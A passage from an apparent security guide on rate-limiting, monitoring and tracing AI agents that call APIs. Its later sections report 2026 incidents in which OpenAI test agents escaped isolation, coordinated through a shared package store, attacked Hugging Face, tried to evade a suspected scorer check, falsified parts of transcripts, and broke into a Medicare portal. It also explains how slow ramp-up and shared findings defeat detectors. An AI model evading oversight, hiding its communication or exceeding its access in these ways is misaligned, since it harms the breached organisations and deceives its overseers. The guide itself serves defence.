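With b = 100 and r = 1 per second, the agent can send 100 requests at once and then one per second, or at most 100 + 3,600 = 3,700 requests in an hour. The capacity b allows a short burst, such as the lookups an agent makes when a bookkeeper asks a complicated question, while the refill rate r limits sustained use.

The API needs to store only two values for each caller, the tokens left and the time of the last update. When a request arrives, it calculates

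tokens = min(b, tokens left + r × seconds since the last update).

If the API runs on several servers, they have to share this count. If ten servers each kept their own bucket, a caller could make 37,000 requests in an hour instead of 3,700.

A limit of this kind slows an attacker, which helps only if someone detects the attack and responds in time. At WorkOS, the first confirmed access came five days before anyone noticed. In five days, a caller limited to one request a second could still make 100 + 432,000 = 432,100 requests.

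### Requests and records

Limiting the number of requests does not cap how much data a caller can take. For example, 3,700 requests return 3,700 records if each returns one record, but 1.85 million if each returns a page of 500. A single export request might return the whole database.

The booking company therefore needs a second bucket that counts records. For patient records, it could set a capacity of 200 and a refill rate of 100 an hour. A caller could then read at most 300 records in an hour, no matter how it split them among requests.

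The API often doesn't know how many records a search will return until it has run the search. One solution is to cap each answer at 50 records, take 50 tokens from the bucket before the search, and return any unused ones afterward. If the API deducted tokens only after sending the answer, several simultaneous searches could all pass before any tokens were deducted.

The company should also count how many different patients' records an agent opens. An agent that opens one patient's record 50 times in a long conversation exposes less data than one that opens 50 patients' records once each.

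The limit on requests is still necessary, because some harmful calls return few records or none. Someone guessing invoice numbers mostly gets "not found" responses, and a refund returns only a receipt. Payments also need the limits on amounts described earlier.

### Whose requests to count

A company has to decide whose activity each bucket counts. The booking company could use these limits for patient records:

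| Bucket for | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User | 60 an hour | An attacker with several logins |
| Clinic | 200 a day | Small thefts at many clinics |
| Agent | 10,000 a day across all clinics | Calls that reach the API through another program |
| Resource | 15,000 a day across all programs | Slow theft that stays below the total |

A call should go ahead only if all four buckets have enough tokens. With the clinic limit alone, a faulty agent could read 200 × 500 = 100,000 records a day. The agent limit reduces that to 10,000.

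The agent limit isn't enough by itself either, because one busy clinic could use it up and leave the other 499 without service. An attacker can also spread the work over many agents to stay below each agent's limit, although the resource limit still applies.

The resource limit also covers routes the company has forgotten, such as a tool still on an old platform. It should be strict for patient records and loose for a public price list.

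As before, the API should take the user and clinic from the verified access token. A developer credential like the one at WorkOS might not identify a person. If it doesn't, a per-user limit won't work, but a limit on the credential or the tool still would.

### Building a baseline

Fixed limits must be high enough to allow the busiest legitimate work. Anomaly detection can find smaller deviations by comparing each session with normal sessions of the same kind.

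The comparison depends on what the log records. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies of agents' logs, distinguishes logging built into the agent's software from logging at a boundary, such as an API or a gateway in front of the tools. Built-in logging can record the agent's plans and each call to the model. But an outsider's agent does not send its logs to the company it enters, so WorkOS could have recorded its activity only at a boundary.

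Wang and colleagues also warn that a detailed log may not contain enough evidence. For example, a full copy of a conversation doesn't show whether the user was allowed to see a record unless the log also includes the permissions in force at the time.

With a suitable log, the booking company can build a detector in four steps.

The company uses five features of each session: the number of calls, records returned, different patients, refused requests and tools used. The most useful features are those an attacker can't avoid changing. A thief can keep to normal working hours, but copying 5,000 records in one session will always raise the number of records returned.

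**Each agent needs a separate baseline for each task.** A support agent might read an average of 8 invoices (standard deviation 3) when it answers a billing question, but 400 (standard deviation 60) when it prepares a monthly report.

**Score the departure.** A simple score is the number of standard deviations from the average:

z = (value − average) / standard deviation.

A billing question that leads the agent to read 35 invoices scores (35 − 8)/3 = 9, which is very unusual. But if the company used one baseline for both tasks, with 95% billing questions and 5% reports, the average would be about 28 and the standard deviation about 87. The same session would score less than 0.1, so nobody would look at it.

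Depending on the score and the possible harm, the system can respond by slowing the session, asking the user for proof of identity, or stopping the session.

The application must supply the task name, because the model is no more reliable for this than for the clinic number. A new clinic has no history, so the company can start with a baseline from clinics of a similar size.

Counts rarely follow a bell curve, so a score above 3 may not be rare. A company can instead set the threshold at the level that one in 1,000 past normal sessions exceeded. This requires several thousand sessions of each kind.

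### How well detectors work in tests

Counting calls detects bulk theft better than it detects manipulation within a session of normal length. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested detectors on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from a public benchmark covering calendars, files, databases and similar tools. The attacks altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both.

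Some detectors used only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its reply. Others used the text of each call and reply, converted into numbers that represent its meaning. Zavrak measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

The detectors that used metadata reached about 0.64. With the text of the calls, a neural network reached 0.891, and a simpler method based on decision trees had the best result, 0.975. Metadata detectors may have little to find if an attacker only replaces one file name with another, because the number and order of calls may stay the same.

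These results apply to tasks the detector had not seen in training. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898. The detector had partly learned to recognise tasks instead of attacks. A company comparing products should therefore ask whether the supplier tested each one on new tasks.

Even the 0.975 figure may overstate how well the detectors would work in real use. The normal sessions came from eight models, while all the attacks targeted just one of them, so a detector could have gained some of its accuracy by recognising that model's style. The detectors also analysed only completed sessions, so they could help an investigator but would flag a bulk theft only after the records had been taken.

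*TraceAegis* (2025) learns the stable parts of an agent's work and checks whether new sessions meet the conditions for each part, so it can look for steps that are out of order or have the wrong content. Its tests included an agent that sorts patients at a clinic. Zavrak summarises its results and those of other detectors, including MindGuard, which looks for tools that attackers have tampered with.

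| Detector | Reported result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | F1 score above 0.94 | Needs labelled templates for each kind of work |
| MindGuard | 94–99% average precision | Needs data from inside the language model |
| A classifier for attack patterns over time | False alarms on 66.7% of harmless data | Trained on 35,000 synthetic records |
| A classifier for failures that produce no error message | Up to 98% detection | Needs labelled examples |

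The tests used different data and measures, so these figures can't be used to rank the detectors. A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flagged every session would catch every attack.

The company also has to keep each tenant's detector logs separate. Debian's *CVE-2026-55583* describes such a failure in Twenty, an open-source system for customer records. Before version 2.9.0, Twenty's tool for monitoring AI agents checked that a user had logged in to some workspace, but not that the requested agent record belonged to that workspace.

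### A hundred false alarms for ten attacks

Harmful sessions are usually rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of the booking company's 10,000 sessions are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Sessions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 |

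About 109 alerts include 9.5 correct ones, or 8.7%. At ten minutes each, staff need 18 hours to review them. If the company raised detection to 100%, the correct share would rise only to 9.1%. If it reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about half the alerts would be correct. At the 66.7% false-alarm rate in Zavrak's summary, it would get more than 6,600 false alerts.

The example is also optimistic. If a detector's scores for attacked and normal sessions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.975 means catching about 67% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, while an AUROC of 0.64 means catching about 3%.

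The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the share of test sessions that are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless sessions scores 0.97 if half the sessions are attacks, but 0.16 if only 10 in 10,000 are.

The number of false alerts also depends on whether the 1% applies to sessions or calls. If each call independently has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a clinic with 40 calls a day has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of at least one false alert that day. On average, about 165 of the 500 clinics would get a false alert each day.

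A second check can reduce false alerts. If it keeps 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 8.6 correct and 5 false alerts remain. This works only if the second check uses different evidence from the first, because two detectors that both count calls will make many of the same mistakes. The company could follow a call count with a check on whether the records fit the task the user approved.

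### Slowing, challenging and stopping a session

An alert that is wrong more than nine times in ten can still justify a mild response. The booking company could set three levels.

| Evidence | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads somewhat more than usual for the task | Slow it by cutting the refill rate to a tenth | The user waits longer |
| The agent reads far more than usual, or several features are unusual | Pause it and ask the user to log in again | About a minute of the user's time |
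| The agent uses a decoy key or another clinic's record reaches the user | Stop the task and cancel its tokens | The user can't work until staff have reviewed the case |

The first response should be automatic, because at WorkOS the bulk retrieval was over before an employee noticed it. For example, the booking company could automatically cut the refill rate for patient records from 100 an hour to 10. During a two-hour review, a session with an empty bucket could then read only 20 more records instead of 200.

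A company can work out when it should stop a session. Let p be the chance that the alert is correct, L the loss that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of interrupting an honest user. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

With p at 8.7%, interrupting a session is worthwhile only if L is more than about 10.5 times C. If an interruption costs $20, the company should stop any session that might cause a loss above $210. A theft of patient records would probably cost far more than that, so the company can reasonably pause a bulk read of them on weak evidence, but it shouldn't interrupt a session over a few extra lookups of opening hours.

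As with approvals, the request to log in again has to appear outside the conversation. Logging in again helps against a stolen session but not against prompt injection, because the real bookkeeper will pass the check while the agent keeps following the injected instruction. After she logs in, the application should therefore show her what the agent was about to do.

Some sessions, such as those that run overnight reports, have no user to ask. For an overnight report, the system can require a valid task number from the application and hold the job for staff if there isn't one. Delaying a report until morning is safer than letting an unknown program keep reading data.

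### When normal behaviour changes

A baseline becomes less accurate when the work changes. For example, every clinic may ask for statements at the end of the month, and a detector whose baseline includes no month-end could flag most of those requests. The 30-day minimum that Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend covers only one month-end, which isn't enough to show how much month-ends vary.

A new model can change an agent's behaviour even if the work stays the same. Suppose billing sessions average 8 calls with a standard deviation of 3, and the company raises an alert above 17 calls. If the counts follow a bell curve, about 13 of every 10,000 legitimate sessions trigger false alerts. If a new model checks its answers more often and averages 12 calls with the same standard deviation, that number rises to about 480.

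To prepare for agent updates, the company can log the version of the model, its instructions and its tools with every session. It can run the new version in 5% of sessions for a week and build a separate baseline before moving everyone to it. The fixed limits on records and payments should stay in place during that week, because the detector can't yet distinguish the new version's normal behavior from an attack.

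An attacker can evade a regularly updated baseline by increasing their activity slowly. If the system learns from the latest sessions every day, an attacker who reads 2% more each day may never trigger an alert, even though they will be reading almost six times as much after 90 days. The company should also compare current activity with an older, fixed baseline.

An intruder may even be present when the company collects its first data. If WorkOS had started learning normal behaviour on 25 October, its baseline would have included the agent's visit.

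### Cheap fixed rules

Some rules need no baseline, because legitimate users have no reason to break them. The booking company could use these:

- Refuse any call to a live system with a developer credential, and alert staff.
- Alert staff to any request that reaches an internal tool from outside the company's network.
- Block a credential that exceeds its limit on records.
- Alert staff when one application requests tokens for several cloud services within a short time. Microsoft and GitGuardian recommend looking for this in Microsoft's cloud, according to Help Net Security.

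Either of the first two rules could have alerted WorkOS on 25 October, five days before the bulk retrieval. They are useful even if the company believes it has already blocked such access. WorkOS's credential controls did not keep the developer credential out of the live tool, and a separate check when someone used it could have caught that failure.

Fixed rules work less well against an agent that stays within its limits and changes only one argument in a call. The company needs the ownership check to protect other clinics from such a call, and a detector that reads content may help find a wrong action within the same clinic. It makes sense to add the fixed rules first because they cost little and produce few alerts.

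According to Bot Mutiny, WorkOS has regularly tested its internet-facing systems with ARTEX since 3 November and is adding alerts for unusual access patterns. Such tests can measure a company's alerts as well as its defences. For example, the booking company could have a tester read invented patient records in bulk and time how long staff take to respond. If they take five days and the agent is limited to 10,000 records a day, a real intruder could steal about 50,000 before anyone intervened.

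## OpenAI's agents in 2026: misuse by many agents at once

In July 2026, three months before a single agent copied WorkOS's records, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were in a cybersecurity test, and they got around the controls that isolated them to reach the internet.

OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which began on 11 July. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. Check Point had found the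 same kind of gap in the isolation between ChatGPT accounts. Each agent sent an average of about 58 messages and files over the five days, or one every two hours, so a limit on how many each agent could send might never have raised an alert.

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and could examine only the dates that OpenAI set. They had about 1,300 long transcripts and relied for much of the reading on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The data also lacked a small part of the messages from the agents under investigation.

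METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, according to Fortune (2026). A service therefore can't rely on signs of hostile intent to detect such attacks.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face noticed

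| Date | What somebody noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board's importance in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
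| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package store | OpenAI took it offline and revoked credentials, then resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual calls involving identities | OpenAI began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

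These dates come from OpenAI, which admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The responders in June knew about the message board, but they were deciding whether to stop one test. They also needed to find out which other agents were using the board.

The two companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and it contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents had stored the files.

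### What carries over to agents that serve customers

OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks rather than customer work and had reduced their safeguards. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The 1,200 agents were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. These figures can't be used to predict how often a support agent will misbehave. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI that also went outside their tests that summer.

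OpenAI's agents shared a credential for the package store, which made it harder to tell them apart, and the store did not keep their activity separate. A company has both of these design faults if its agents share a service account and a memory.

The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that, by mistake, had no solution. A support agent also gets impossible tasks, for example when a bookkeeper asks for an invoice that the API refuses to return. The company should therefore accept "I can't do this" as a valid result, and its tests should not reward an agent for finding a way around a refusal.

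### How misuse grows with the number of agents

Agents that work separately multiply the number of attempts. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible ways into a system works. An agent that tries ten of them at random has a 1% chance of getting in. If 100 agents do this without communicating, the chance that at least one gets in is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

Agents that share their findings never have to repeat a failed attempt. Together, the same 100 agents can try all 1,000 ways, so they are certain to find the one that works. This takes about 500 attempts on average, and the successful agent can then tell the others.

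| | 100 separate agents | 100 agents that share findings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group finds the way in | 63% | 100% |
| Agents that get in | 1 on average | Up to 100 |
| Failed attempts per agent | About 10 | About 5 |

When agents share their findings, the group does more damage but each agent fails less often, so a detector that counts failures per agent has fewer to count.

OpenAI's agents also divided the work. Some ran experiments that might have made them fail their own tasks but gave the others useful information. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that originated with it.

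Agents that share a fault fail together, just as faulty instructions can spoil every session on the same day. Many of OpenAI's agents assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found an answer, and they put great effort into evading this check, although OpenAI had not built one as far as METR could tell.

Agents that share a fault are also less reliable at checking each other's work. If a second agent reviews the first agent's refunds and each misses 5% of the wrong ones, 0.25% of wrong refunds get past both when their errors are independent, but 5% do when they make exactly the same errors. A fixed rule or a person is a better second check.

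### Limits on totals

Suppose the booking company lets clinics connect their own agents. One operator (the company that runs an agent) supplies 1,000 of these agents, two for each of the 500 clinics, and each reads 50 patient records an hour. That is below the limit of 60 an hour for each user, and it may look normal compared with each agent's baseline. Together, the agents read 50,000 records an hour.

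The clinic and resource limits described earlier apply here too, and the company can add a total for each operator.

| Total for | Example limit | Time until the agents reach it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2,000 an hour | 2.4 minutes | An attacker can spread agents over several operators |
| Clinic (tenant) | 200 a day | 2 hours | The agents can take 100,000 records before every clinic reaches its limit |
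| All patient records (resource) | 15,000 a day | 18 minutes | Every other user loses access too |

The operator limit works fastest here and doesn't affect other operators' customers. It has to be based on how many people the operator serves, because 2,000 an hour would be too low for a popular agent with 5,000 honest users. The company can set the limit from the operator's past traffic and raise it when the operator announces new customers.

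Tracking total activity on a resource is also useful where nobody expects much of it. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). An alert set at ten edits a day would have fired early, regardless of which agents wrote the posts.

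### A cost or proof of identity for each new agent

Limits on individual agents are weak if an attacker can create new ones for nothing. If each new identity costs c and can read q records before the company blocks it, the cost of taking R records is roughly

c × R / q.

At $1 per identity and 50 records each, 50,000 records cost $1,000, or two cents a record. A $20 deposit, which the company returns after 90 days of normal use, raises this to about 40 cents. A patient's record may be worth more than that to a thief, so a deposit only discourages attacks on less valuable data. Puzzles and delays are weaker still. AI Central (2026) points out that such measures rely on the attacker eventually giving up, which a person is more likely to do than a program.

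Proof of identity gives better protection because it lets the company count many agents as one customer. Operators can prove who they are with signed web requests, and each clinic can approve its own agents through its administrator's login. All of a verified business's agents then share one allowance, so creating another thousand agents doesn't increase it. Agents without proof of identity can share a single small allowance for public information and get no access to patient records.

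New agents can also start with lower limits. If each may read only five records an hour in its first week, 1,000 new agents can read 5,000 an hour instead of 50,000, and the company has a week to notice that so many arrived together.

### Links between sessions

An attacker may still register agents under different names. To find the connections, the company can compare sessions for four signs.

| Sign | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
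|---|---|---|
| Credential | Two agents use the same stolen or decoy key | Two colleagues use their clinic's shared login |
| Target | Two agents request the same unusual records in the same order | Both read the public price list |
| Timing | One agent repeatedly continues where another stopped | Both start work at 9:00 |
| Signing key | The key belongs to one small business | A large operator signs for all its customers with one key |

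How much a match proves depends on how often unrelated sessions match too. If agents in the same group always share a sign, and a fraction m of unrelated pairs also share it, a match multiplies the odds of a connection by 1/m. For independent signs,

new odds = old odds × 1/m₁ × 1/m₂.

Suppose the odds that two sessions belong together start at 1 to 10,000. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 shares a credential, a shared credential makes the odds even. If the sessions also request the same unusual list of records, as one unrelated pair in 1,000 does, the odds rise to 1,000 to 1. But if 60% of customers use the same agent, seeing it in both sessions multiplies the odds by only 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

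The connection between OpenAI and Hugging Face was convincing for the same reason. Unrelated incidents would rarely share credentials, a server name and an outside account.

### False links and privacy

Weak signs that sessions are connected produce many false links because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of sessions. A thousand sessions make 499,500 pairs. If similar timing links 0.2% of unrelated pairs, the company gets about 1,000 false links, or an average of two per session.

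Chains make this worse because if session A matches B and B matches C, a simple system puts all three in one group. With two random links per session, about 80% of the thousand sessions would end up in a single group, although nobody was working together. Requiring two independent signs, each with a 0.2% false-match rate, would leave only about two false pairs.

Unrelated users of one popular agent are especially easy to mistake for a coordinated group. Their requests may come from the same cloud addresses, use the same signing key and follow the same steps, and an update can change all their behaviour at once. Because these signs can all result from using the same agent, the company should count them as one piece of evidence. It should also compare the sessions with others from the same operator, since behaviour that is unusual for a person may be normal for that agent.

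The response also has to allow for mistakes. If ten clinics' agents are copying records and the company blocks their operator, which serves 300 clinics, it cuts off 290 innocent ones. The company can first lower the limit on the operator's total use and stop bulk reads, then block the ten clinics once it has stronger evidence.

To link sessions, the company has to keep records of what people did across accounts. The records can reveal, for instance, that a bookkeeper works for two competing clinics. The company can store keyed hashes instead of the credentials, and let analysts see names only after two independent signs connect a group. It should not use these records for marketing or to judge how hard a clinic's staff work.

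If the booking company removed every link between files and users, it couldn't tell who was affected by a leak. According to AI Central, OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from users on public websites, and OpenAI could not match the images to the accounts that had uploaded them, so it couldn't identify the people affected. The booking company can attach a random owner number to each file and keep the list that connects numbers to clinics in a separate, restricted store.

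### Stopping a whole group

OpenAI shut its agents down in stages. On 20 July it stopped the cybersecurity test and blocked anyone from restarting it. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

The booking company can prepare by keeping a list of all running agents, with the operator, user, task, model version and launch time of each. Staff can then stop a whole group, such as every agent with a certain model version that started after Friday's update. The login server should then refuse new tokens to those agents, as with a cancelled task. The company should rehearse the stop, then check whether any agents are still making calls.

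It also has to close the channel the agents used to communicate. After the July outage, OpenAI removed the common credential from new work and restricted what agents could request from the package store. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages in the package store. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. Before restarting any agents, a company should copy their shared storage for investigators, empty it, and replace every credential it contained.

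Investigators should rely on the gateway's log rather than the agents' own transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

OpenAI could stop these agents because it ran them, while Hugging Face could only block requests and cancel credentials. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish a system in which one organisation governs every agent from an open environment with no central authority. When outside agents misuse the booking company's API, the company is in Hugging Face's position. It can refuse their calls, but it needs their operator to stop them from trying elsewhere.

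### The Medicare portal

Finding an agent's operator can take months. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test got past the blocks on a website with statistics on medical services and reached non-public files. The site was run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, 84 days later.

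OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The minister responsible asked for the old site's data to be moved to the government's newer platform.

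Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the breach. AI Central writes that OpenAI notified the authorities three months after detecting the activity, which would put detection in June. OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The August date has better support, and AI Central may have counted the three months from the breach itself.

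### Tracing agent traffic to its operator

The agent needed no account or password to enter the site, so the agency had no account holder to look up. At a parliamentary inquiry, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

A service that does notice suspicious requests can start tracing them from their time and network address. The address often identifies only a cloud provider, which can forward a complaint to the right customer. A signed request identifies the operator directly, but an agent that has escaped its controls may not sign its requests. The service should then send the suspected operator the exact times, addresses and targets, so the operator can search its logs for a matching run.

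Both sides should confirm the match with a detail that outsiders wouldn't know. OpenAI mentioned in its email that the agent had created a small test file on the server. If the agency found a file with the right contents and creation time, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI had identified the right incident.

A service that deletes its logs after 30 days can't use them to check a notice that arrives on day 84. The booking company could delete the contents of requests after 30 days but keep the time, address, signing key, target and result for a year. This would protect patients' privacy better than keeping everything and still let the company check a late report.

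Operators also need searchable records. OpenAI told the inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for others, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If an operator records the destination of every outside call as it happens, staff do not need to reread every transcript to list the organisations that a faulty group of agents contacted. They still have to examine the calls to find which caused harm.

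### Why notice can be late

Several delays added up in the Medicare case.

| Stage | Time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 55 days | OpenAI found the breach in a review of past agent runs |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 days | OpenAI was still checking the facts |
| Email to first reading | 35½ hours | The email went to a public mailbox that staff checked daily |
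| First reading to confirmation | 4 days | Technical checks, with a weekend in between |

The longest delay came before OpenAI recorded the breach. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI has since begun to monitor models in real time during tests, with an alarm for forbidden internet activity. He said this let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

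Kwon said OpenAI had waited in August to learn more of the facts, and that its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical contacts. He now thinks it is better to give notice with partial information. That is the better rule, because waiting can leave a flaw open for weeks, whereas the recipient can check a mistaken notice in some hours. Early notice also gives the recipient a chance to save its logs.

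Organizations other than AI companies also give notice late. An audit found that Services Australia itself reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the inquiry that reporting such incidents was voluntary. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia would make reporting mandatory, and his government plans to introduce a law in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government accepted a more cautious recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The recommendation sets no deadline for companies.

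The booking company can put a deadline in its contracts with operators now. It could require a first notice within 48 hours of a credible sign that an agent has accessed data without permission. The notice would give the times, addresses, interface and any credentials involved, and say whether the activity has stopped, even if the cause is still unknown. The operator should send it to the booking company's 24-hour security contact, and telephone if nobody confirms receipt within an hour.
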